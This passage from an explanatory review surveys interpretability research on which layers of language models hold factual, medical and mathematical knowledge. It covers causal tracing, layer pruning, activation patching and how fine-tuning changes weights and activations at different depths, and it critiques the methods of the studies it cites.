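The link between facts and middle layers owes much to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how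 much of the answer's probability returned:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is expected because they are so close to the output.

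In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their noisy state, then restored activations from the lowest layers. Restoring these activations no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on MLP blocks further up. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP blocks retrieve properties of the subject as the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

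Layer 15 is at 31% of depth, towards the early end of the middle range. The location is less exact than a single layer number suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains that, in practice, causal tracing restores several adjacent layers together, and gives an example with ten, which would be about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any given fact equally well.

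Causal tracing supports the idea that models recall facts in their middle layers, but it did not compare subject areas. A medical fact and a fact about a landmark could both follow that pattern. Showing that the layers differ by domain would require separate evidence.

### More than one route to a fact

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that can retrieve a fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

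They first found the earliest layer after which Merkel's name needed no more processing, by copying the name's activations from one layer into every later layer and checking whether the model still answered "German". They then tried to skip as many of the remaining layers as possible, inserting into each skipped layer activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name. In the paper's illustrative example, the search arrives at layers 4 and 8.

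For most facts, this minimal set ended in the early-to-middle layers, which agrees with causal tracing. But it contained more than one layer, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set that was longer and extended into later layers.

Layers can therefore stand in for each other, as experts can, so a small drop in accuracy after ablating a layer doesn't show that the layer plays no part in recall.

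### Drugs, molecules and proteins

Khwaja and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a version of Llama trained on biomedical text. The models answered 90% and 92% of the drug-class questions correctly. Patching the residual stream in any of the first ten of 32 layers, at the drug class's name, changed the answer. The effects were strongest at tokens before the last one in the name, whereas Meng and colleagues found them strongest at the last token.

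The design partly explains this. The two questions differ only in the drug class, so restoring all of its tokens before the first layer would recreate the original question. Early patches to the residual stream are therefore almost certain to work, and it is more informative that they stop working after about layer 10. By then, attention has presumably copied the necessary information to later tokens. The wording may also matter, because "vasoconstrictor agents" and "bronchoconstrictor agents" both end in "agents", so the last token initially contains nothing that a patch could restore.

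Khwaja and colleagues also patched the outputs of MLP blocks. Patching a single block had little effect, so they patched windows of about ten blocks. Windows in the early layers worked well, and the largest effect at the drug-class tokens averaged 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the prompt's last token. This suggests that early MLP blocks help to process drug classes. But each window covers almost a third of the model, so it is too wide to distinguish the first fifth of the layers from the start of the middle.

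*Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) examined whether models connect different identifiers for the same substance, and found that the most effective layers differed between two scientific domains. In the protein experiment, models had to predict one of nine locations from a protein's accession, a code in a database. They ranked the correct location first for only about 12% of proteins. When the researchers inserted activations from prompts that used a more familiar verbal description, this rose to 38–63%, depending on the model. The insertion worked best at 78–98% of depth, compared with 50–75% in chemistry.

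This is some of the most direct evidence that the useful depth can vary by domain. However, patches near the output may work because they supply something close to the answer itself, as the late centroid shifts in *The Shape of Wisdom* may have done. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* treats the protein result only as evidence that the inserted activations are sufficient, not as evidence of where protein knowledge is located.

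### The medical maps

The maps that Marinescu and colleagues released in October 2025 cover Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, MedGemma-27B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. They combined four methods:

- **Clustering:** They ran statements such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and measured how well each layer's activations grouped related items, such as drugs from the same medical specialty.
- **Weight sensitivity:** They measured how strongly the model's error on a question depended on the weights of each layer.
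- **Layer removal:** They removed one layer at a time, and GPT-4o graded the damage to the model's response from 1 to 10.
- **Activation patching:** They copied block outputs between prompts such as "chest pain and shortness of breath", for which the expected diagnosis was angina, and "chest pain and coughing", for which it was pneumonia.

The full map for Llama 3.3-70B gives these ranges:

| Type of knowledge | Layers | Relative depth |
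|---|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 | 0–6% |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 | 0–11% and 19–50% |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 | 0–6% or 34–46% |
| Drugs | 15–45 | 19–56% |
| Dosage (inconclusive) | 0–40 | 0–50% |

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama stores most medical knowledge in the first half of its layers, but for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses placed it in the second half. Even if all these results are accurate, a hospital couldn't use the Llama layer ranges to choose which layers of another model to train.

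### Why any model would produce a map

For three of the methods, Marinescu and colleagues smoothed the scores and kept up to three ranges of layers above the 75th percentile. In an 80-layer model, about 20 layers will always exceed that threshold, even if the scores are random noise. Two methods that each picked 20 layers at random would agree on

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{80} = 5$$

layers on average. Agreement between methods is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds what chance would produce, and the maps don't include that comparison.

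For clustering, they selected the three layers over which the score rose fastest. Every model has such a window too. The choice makes some sense, because later layers can retain information that an earlier one adds, but it strongly affects the result. In Llama, the clustering scores themselves peaked at layer 58 for diseases, 63 for symptoms and 78 for drugs grouped by specialty, or 73–98% of depth. Even these peak scores were weak, at 0.16–0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

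The bigger problem is the lack of non-medical controls. One of the patching prompts is "For migraine, a common symptom is", with "headache" as the answer. A matching control could be "For France, a common language is", with "French" as the answer. If both prompts depended on layers 15–40, that range would reflect factual recall in general rather than knowledge of symptoms.

A related problem is that the map combines four different tasks into a single location for age. The clustering prompt was "He is 20 years old", the weight-sensitivity prompt was about the legal age of adulthood, and the layer-removal prompt was about how long people live around the world. Only the patching prompt, which compared a 75-year-old with a five-year-old who both had memory problems, required medical knowledge.

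Some of the patching scores are also hard to interpret. Marinescu and colleagues note that the normalised effect usually lies between 0 and 1, but for drug dosage the best layer scored 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen-32B. In Clinical Camel 70B, one of six further medical models they measured, it scored 21.25, with a standard deviation of 46.75. Scores this large and variable suggest that the denominator was often close to zero, perhaps because the models hardly distinguished a 5 mg dose from a 100 mg one.

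### Critical layers for mathematics

Mathematics gives a clearer pattern. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) removed each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in turn and tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K, which has school-level problems, and MATH500, which has 500 harder ones. It used TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as a comparison.

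| Model | Critical layers for mathematics | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 and 18 of 32 | 47% and 56% |

Removing these layers lowered mathematical accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were only 10–30%. Removing one of the first layers left the models unable to write coherent text.

The same layers remained critical after further training. Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The same layers were also critical at all five difficulty levels in MATH500. This suggests that pretraining determines where the critical layers are and that later training mostly builds on them.

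The role of these layers is less certain. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how long she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen still calculated that Joy reads 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300.

Such errors can compound in long solutions. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly in $0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$ of cases. If damage lowers the accuracy of each step to 90%, that falls to $0.90^{10} \approx 35\%$. The same damage would lower accuracy on a single-step trivia question by only nine percentage points. The contrast between mathematics and TriviaQA may therefore come partly from the length of the answers. Trivia may also have more backup routes of the kind Hochman and colleagues found.

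In a follow-up from the same group, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Scores still dropped sharply when they removed layers near the middle, which shows that those layers contribute to the calculation itself and that length isn't the whole explanation.

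The follow-up also found that removing layer 23 from the instruction-tuned Qwen model sharply increased unmatched brackets in the code it wrote. So layer 23, the most critical layer for mathematics in Qwen, also supports a skill outside mathematics. It lies in the last fifth of the model, which counts against the idea that the middle layers do all the demanding work. But it may be important because many tasks need precise, step-by-step operations, rather than because it holds mathematical knowledge.

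### The test can change the answer

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* compared two ways of scoring the same damaged models. A likelihood test compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, while a generation test has the model write its answer. The likelihood test is easier for a damaged model to pass. If damage lowers the probability of the right option from 0.60 to 0.02 and that of the best wrong option from 0.10 to 0.01, the model still passes, although it would almost never write the right answer.

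On MMLU, likelihood scores for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B fell mainly when the study removed the earliest layers. When the models had to generate answers to the same questions, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large drops. A researcher could therefore locate the same knowledge at different depths just by changing how the test is scored.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B also varied by task:

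| Task | Scoring | Layers that mattered most | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, a test of common sense | Likelihood | Earliest | About 30 points |
| Retrieving a value stored under a key | Likelihood | First few | About 80 points |
| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics | Likelihood | Early and middle | About 6 points |
| GSM8K, written solutions | Generation | Early and middle | 60 points or more |

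The last two rows both concern mathematics in the same model, but their largest drops differ by a factor of about ten. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B depended most on layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer). Removing certain attention heads from layer 35 alone lowered its score by about 60 points.

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* concludes that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across the layers, which seems to contradict Nepal and colleagues. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and their results differ less than their conclusions do. In *Demystifying*, distillation made the deeper layers slightly less critical, but both models were still highly sensitive to losing some early and middle layers.

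### Are late layers generic or redundant?

Removing a redundant layer would not harm a model, while removing a generic layer would reduce its performance by a similar amount in every domain. For a time, the evidence seemed to favour redundancy.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers from several models. They reasoned that if a block of $n$ layers barely changes the residual stream, the model should cope without it. They measured the change as an angle at the last token:

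$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

A value of 0 means the direction stays the same, and 0.5 means it turns by a right angle. The deeper layers usually changed the direction least, except for the last one, which Gromov and colleagues advise against ever removing. After removing a block, they repaired some of the damage with a little fine-tuning.

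Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly level until a large share of the layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The threshold was 45–55% for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen models. This suggests that much of the knowledge needed for MMLU is available without the deeper layers. But MMLU requires only the letter of an answer, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model had lost the ability to produce a word such as "ethosuximide". On GSM8K, any amount of pruning reduced performance.

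In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on the current prediction and on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They infer that these later layers make mostly independent adjustments to the next word rather than computing results for later use.

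This helps reconcile the findings. Small adjustments may rarely change which of four answer letters ranks first, but a written solution requires hundreds of correct predictions in a row. But Csordás and colleagues used only ten GSM8K problems in their main experiments, which is too few to show whether late layers make the same kind of adjustment in every subject.

Later work on long reasoning rules out redundancy more firmly. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), Wang, Lyu and colleagues pruned layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, two models that write long chains of thought. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, dropped sharply after two or three layers were removed and was near zero once 10% were gone. Its MMLU score declined only gradually.

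The pruned models often repeated themselves. In s1.1-7B, removing the single layer that seemed least important raised the share of responses stuck in a loop from 30% to 83%. Fine-tuning on 10,000 reasoning examples almost eliminated the verbatim loops in the pruned models but did not restore their original accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed layers one at a time, nearly every layer mattered on AIME24.

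Shrestha and colleagues found a similar limit with shorter problems. They pruned a quarter of the layers, then retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the intact model. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below its original 79.3%. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered from 2.1% to 65.2%, but had scored 89.4% before pruning. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. On classification tasks, pruned models could regain about 90% of their original performance even with less favourable training.

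The damage also depended on what the models had to write. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, performance on mathematics and code dropped sharply for certain layers, which varied by model, while news summaries stayed mostly intact. These differences could come from the subject, the length of the answer or how precise it must be. Comparing written medical and legal answers of similar length and difficulty would better test whether late layers are generic.

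## What does fine-tuning change, and at what depth?

Removing layers shows what a finished model depends on, but not what fine-tuning contributed. For that, researchers compare a model before and after training.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its guidelines, and the new version answers more epilepsy questions correctly. To see what changed, a researcher could compare the two models' weights, their activations on the same text, or the mechanism each uses to produce an answer, meaning the components involved and how they work together. These comparisons can easily lead to different conclusions. A small change to the weights of layer 10 could alter the activations of every later layer. Large changes in activations could also affect only the style of an answer, while the same layers as before retrieve the name of the recommended drug.

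### Measuring change in weights and activations

Treat all the weights of layer $\ell$ as one long list of numbers, $W_\ell$, and write $\Delta W_\ell$ for the difference that training makes. The relative weight change is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of the list as a vector. If the weights have a length of 100 and the change has a length of 2, the relative change is 2%.

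Without the division, large matrices can seem to change most just because they have more entries. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) didn't use the division when it compared changes after continued pretraining on Tibetan text. The largest changes were in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the one that produces the final token scores, followed by MLP matrices in middle and late layers. The first two matrices have a row for every token in the vocabulary, so their size may explain part of the result. Training on Tibetan is also likely to require larger changes to the token vectors than training on English medical text, which uses mostly familiar words.

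For activations, one common measure is the Procrustes distance. The researcher runs the same texts through both models and collects one layer's vectors in two matrices, $X$ from the original model and $Y$ from the fine-tuned one. After centring both matrices and scaling them to the same size, the distance is

$$\Delta_P = \min_R \lVert X - YR\rVert$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. A value of 0 means that the two sets of vectors match after rotation, and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ means that they are essentially unrelated.

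Allowing rotation makes sense when testing whether the layer still arranges texts in the same way, with epilepsy questions close together and far from contract disputes. But the measure can miss changes that affect the model's output. If fine-tuning rotated every vector at layer 20 by the same rotation, the distance would be 0, yet later layers with unchanged weights would still read information along the old directions.

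### The measure can change the conclusion

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared two measures on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Both used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One compared the raw activations, and the other compared the strengths of SAE features. These are the results after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another:

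| Layer | Relative depth | Similarity of raw activations | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27% | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 85% | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The raw activations change substantially near the output, even though their cosine similarity at layer 22 is 0.96. If the similarity is $c$, the part of the new vector at right angles to the old one is a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the new vector's length. That is about 9% at layer 7 and 28% at layer 22. Chopra instead concludes that the activations look almost undisturbed, while the SAE reveals large hidden changes.

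The SAEs may exaggerate the change. Their features switch off when their input falls below a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can turn a feature off completely. Google also trained these SAEs on the original model, so they may describe the fine-tuned model less accurately. The change is largest at layer 22 by both measures, but a researcher who used only one could conclude that fine-tuning had barely changed the model or that it had changed much of it, depending on the measure.

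### Change usually grows towards the output

The most extensive evidence on depth comes from Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, which covers 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but the set also included two models of other kinds. Billa measured the Procrustes distance at seven depths between 10% and 100%, using 290 test inputs, and fitted a straight line to the results:

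$$\Delta_P(d) = \alpha d + \beta$$

Here $d$ is relative depth, and a positive slope $\alpha$ means that fine-tuning changes activations more in layers closer to the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs and slightly negative (−0.03) in the other.

The training setups favoured this result to some extent. The 190 runs were split equally among five setups. One froze the bottom half of the layers, which makes a positive slope very likely. Another gave later layers a higher learning rate; in a 12-layer model, the first layer's rate was about 57% of the last layer's. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate, and when LoRA adapted all layers, so freezing and uneven learning rates don't explain the whole pattern.

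Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and found that activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) found a similar trend in BERT, an older bidirectional model. Weight changes can follow the same pattern. In OLMo2-13B, Zhao and colleagues found that they roughly doubled in size between the early layers and the last.

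The final layer's share of the change varies by model. Billa also used CKA, which compares how two models arrange the same texts relative to one another. The final layer accounted for 41% of the total CKA change across the seven depths in BERT-base and 47% in Pythia-160M, but 98% in GPT-2 and essentially 100% in OPT-125M. The last two figures are suspiciously high, because a few very large activation values can dominate a similarity score, as they can an SAE's score, and hide changes in everything else.

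The slope also tended to be steeper when the new training objective differed more from the original one. In Pythia-160M, it averaged 0.12 when training continued with next-word prediction and 0.36 with SimCSE, which trains a model to give each sentence a distinctive vector. Continued pretraining on medical journals also keeps the original objective, so one might expect a fairly gentle slope there.

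Billa varied the training objective but used Wikipedia text in every run. The results therefore show where models change when they learn a new task or practise an old one on encyclopaedia articles, but not where they change when they learn medicine.

### Giving every layer the same update

Training works backwards from the error at the output, so late layers may change most simply because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after every training step, so that each layer's weights changed by the same relative amount, $\tau = 0.1\%$:

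$$\Delta W_\ell' = \tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell$$

This keeps the direction of each update and changes only its size. Here is an invented example with two layers:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weights | 100 | 50 |
| Length of the original update | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Relative update | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Length of the rescaled update | 0.10 | 0.05 |
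| Relative update after rescaling | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The control multiplies layer 3's update by five and halves layer 11's. If the slope were caused only by larger updates in later layers, it should disappear.

It disappeared in some models and not in others. One relevant difference is how the blocks in a layer connect. In a sequential design, the MLP block receives the attention block's output, whereas in a parallel design both blocks read the same vector. These are the slopes for next-word prediction:

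| Model | Design | Standard slope | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.17 | 0.27 |

In models with up to 350 million parameters, the slope persisted in 10 of 12 combinations of model and objective with the sequential design, but in only 2 of 8 with the parallel one. It was especially fragile in generative models trained with objectives such as SimCSE. Billa attributes this fragility to early layers receiving almost no training signal from these objectives, so that enlarging their updates mostly amplified noise.

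The difference between designs did not hold at a larger scale. With equal updates, Pythia's slope was zero at 160 million parameters but was steeper than OPT's at more than a billion. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the control runs stopped at 1.4 billion parameters, much smaller than most models that companies adapt.

Pythia-160M also has a peak in the middle layers that the slope of zero doesn't show. With equal updates, the Procrustes distance was 0.37 at 10% depth, 0.96 at 40% and 0.48 at the output. This is some evidence that middle layers respond most to training. However, the equal updates changed the model far more than standard training, which produced a distance of only 0.09 at 40% depth. The peak may therefore show where heavy training disrupts the model, rather than where ordinary fine-tuning would add knowledge.

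Even a slope that remains after the control does not prove that late layers contribute more to the change. Each layer receives vectors that the earlier layers have already altered, so changes can accumulate with depth. The activations at 90% depth could differ greatly from the original ones even if every layer contributed equally.

### The layers that change most may not matter most

Li and colleagues tested whether the layers that fine-tuning changes most are also the ones the fine-tuned model relies on. They scored the connections between components, such as the path from an attention head in one layer to an MLP block in a later one. The score estimates how much the model's preference for the right answer would fall if that connection carried activations from a damaged prompt. For question answering, the damaged prompt had the answer masked out of the passage.

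The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of each model's performance. They were concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. The important layers were often not the ones whose attention patterns or activations had changed most, and Li and colleagues describe the relationship between importance and change as weak. This is consistent with Nepal and colleagues' finding that the critical layers for mathematics stay the same through later training.

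Fine-tuning on one task also tended to damage a dissimilar task more when the two relied on more of the same components. Li and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by freezing the shared components and training the rest. It is unclear whether a model fine-tuned on medicine would lose legal skills in this way, because the tasks they studied differ in format as well as content, while medical and legal questions can have the same format.

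### Medical fine-tuning leaves most of the model intact

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied real domain adaptation by comparing medical versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 with the model each was built from. They ran medical papers through the models and recorded which MLP neurons were active at each layer.

The original and medical models activated mostly the same neurons, but the layers where they differed varied by model family. In Llama, the differences rose sharply in the final layers. In Qwen, they rose and fell throughout the model. In Phi, they peaked early, fell, rose gradually and fell again at the end. If medical knowledge always entered at the same depth, one would expect the pattern to be more consistent across families.

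Tanwar and colleagues call the full difference in weights a tuning vector:

$$T = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. They report that removing this vector makes the models worse, but by definition, subtracting all of $T$ from the fine-tuned model gives back the original. The test therefore measures the total effect of fine-tuning, and that effect varied enormously:

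| Medical version of | Average medical accuracy | After removing the tuning vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.2% | 74.4% |
| Phi-3.5 | 79.3% | 78.9% |

The large drop for Llama is unlikely to be mainly a loss of medical knowledge. Its developers had started from a model without instruction training, so the tuning vector also contained the ability to follow instructions. Without the vector, the share of responses in a valid format fell from 99.6% to 54.7%. The medical version of Phi-3.5 is a better test of what medical training adds, because it started from a model that could already follow instructions. Medical training added less than half a percentage point on these questions.

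### Do MLP blocks gain new directions?

Tanwar and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning strengthens directions that a weight matrix already uses or introduces new ones. They found each original matrix's $k$ strongest directions, collected them in $U_k$, and measured how much of the change lay along them:

$$\text{SSA} = \frac{\lVert U_k U_k^\top T\rVert}{\lVert T\rVert}$$

Here $T$ is the part of the tuning vector that belongs to that matrix, and SSA stands for subspace alignment. A score near 1 means the change mostly reuses existing directions, and a lower score means more of the change lies in new ones.

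| Weight matrix | Medical Llama 3 | Medical Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, four matrices | 0.75–0.97 | 0.81–0.99 |
| MLP, two matrices that expand the vector | 0.28 | 0.20–0.21 |
| MLP, matrix that projects it back | 0.98 | 0.99 |

They conclude that attention heads mostly amplify existing directions, while MLP blocks gain new ones. The claim about MLP blocks holds only for the two matrices that expand the vector, which determine when each neuron is active. The third MLP matrix determines what active neurons write into the residual stream, and fine-tuning changed it almost entirely along existing directions. If the scores are meaningful, fine-tuning mainly made existing neurons respond to new inputs.

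But the shape of a matrix also affects its score. For a completely random change to a matrix with $m$ rows, the expected score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

In Llama 3 8B, the two expanding matrices have 14,336 rows but at most 4,096 independent directions, so a random change to either would score no more than about 0.53. The matrix that projects back has 4,096 rows, and a random change to it could score close to 1. Part of the contrast could therefore come from the shapes of the matrices rather than from what the model learned in fine-tuning. Versions of Qwen2.5 for code and mathematics showed the same contrast, which is consistent with either explanation. Comparing the scores with those of random changes would help to separate the two.

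The scores are also averages over layers, so they don't show whether the new directions are in the middle layers or near the output.

The tuning vectors for medicine were at right angles to those for mathematics and code. Two unrelated vectors with billions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so this doesn't show that each domain has its own place in the weights. Fine-tuning on two domains could change the same layers by the same amount and still produce this result.

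Researchers at IBM compared general, instruction-tuned and domain-adapted models in law and medicine. They reduced the models' activations to the two directions with the most variation and measured how far their centre moved from one model to another. The domain-adapted models usually shifted more than other models in the same family, though the amount varied. The models' activations were easier to tell apart in law than in medicine. This suggests that adaptation changes activations in a recognisable way, but the shift could come from a new style of answer as easily as from new knowledge.

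### A medical model that overuses old components

Domain training can also fail to improve domain knowledge. In Keng and Sun's tests on hospital notes, UltraMedical, the medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than the general model on both tasks. It scored two points lower at choosing definitions, which could be chance because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Its deficit in recognising jargon was too large to be chance. On that task, only the general model was right in 368 cases, and only the medical model was right in 197. In 367 of those 368 cases, the medical model labelled an ordinary term as jargon.

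The two models nevertheless relied on similar components. Keng and Sun ranked attention heads and MLP blocks by how accurately each one predicted the answer on its own. On definitions, the same four components ranked highest in both models: one attention head in each of layers 17, 26 and 31, and the MLP block of layer 29. All four are in the range described earlier, layers 17–31. Removing the top 20 components reduced both models to guessing, and the damage was about the same when the components were chosen using the other model's ranking.

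If the components are the same, the medical model may be worse because it gives some of them too much influence. To test this, Keng and Sun left the model's own weights alone and trained one multiplier $w_j$ for each component:

$$\text{answer score} = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is component $j$'s direct contribution to the score of an answer, and every $w_j$ starts at 1. For the medical model, training reduced the multipliers of one attention head in layer 30 and the MLP block of layer 29 almost to zero. After training, the model no longer classified "tablet" in a list of medications as jargon. Its accuracy on the jargon task rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the same procedure lowered the general model's accuracy from 58.8% to 57.8%.

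Re-weighting therefore explains some of the damage, but the medical model stayed below the general model's original score and gained almost nothing on definitions.

The method counts only direct contributions to the output, so it could miss a reorganisation deeper inside the model. Removing components doesn't solve this problem, because Keng and Sun chose which ones to remove by their direct contributions. They also note that UltraMedical's training data and procedure could have caused the differences, so the results don't show the effect of medical content alone.

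Some of the relevant components may respond to technical language in several fields, not just medicine. Keng and Sun found nine that ranked highly for jargon in both medicine and materials science but not on a general reading test. The two strongest were in layers 18 and 20 of the general model. A model may therefore have such components before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on one field may simply make them more active.

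### Known facts stay where they were

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether facts move because it uses activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. It compares Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions given either supervised fine-tuning or the full process of turning a base model into an assistant.

The researchers gave the models pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one token and layer at a time, and measured how much this moved the model towards answering "TRUE". The measurements show at which tokens and layers the information that decides the answer is available.

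For the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which probably raised these figures because large parts of two maps could then match exactly despite small differences in the original values. Some individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the effects appeared at the same tokens in both models, and there was no sign that facts had moved to a different depth.

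Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The researchers infer that post-training keeps the old ways of representing facts and adds new ones. The base model may be unable to use the new ones.

The test covered simple facts about cities, comparisons of numbers and translations of Spanish words. The base models probably knew most of these already, so the results provide little evidence about where fine-tuning stores a fact the model has never seen.

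### Two routes to a newly learned fact

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on new facts about made-up films and their casts. It examined which of the changed weights a model needed to name a co-star when completing a sentence about one actor in a film.

Activation patching is poorly suited to that question, because a patch to the residual stream also carries what earlier layers wrote there. Dynamic weight grafting swaps weights instead. For each component $c$ and token position $t$, the researcher chooses which model's weights to use:

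$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\\[2pt] \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma_c(t)$ acts as a switch. The residual stream remains in place, and only the computation applied to it changes.

Suppose a model has learned from fine-tuning that an invented drug, Calmivane, treats absence seizures. The prompt is "Calmivane is a treatment for". There are two obvious places to use the fine-tuned weights:

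- **At the name:** If the fine-tuned weights process only "Calmivane" and the model still gives the right answer, they must have added the information to the name's vector. Attention in the original model can then carry it to the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues call this enrichment.
- **At the last word:** If the fine-tuned weights process only "for" and the answer is still right, they can retrieve the fact from an ordinary vector for the name just before the model answers. This is recall.

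In the film experiments, using the fine-tuned weights at both places nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. When they were used everywhere else instead, the model performed little better than the original. In some cases, one route was enough. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT2-XL and Pythia, while enrichment seemed strongest in GPT2-XL.

Nief and colleagues then looked for the components responsible for recall. To separate knowledge of a particular film from the general skill of completing sentences about films, they trained two models. They trained one on sentences that gave each pair of actors in only one order, such as "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage", and the other on sentences that gave both orders. Models that learn a fact in one direction usually can't reverse it, so the first model could still complete the sentence when the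 order changed, but not with the right name.

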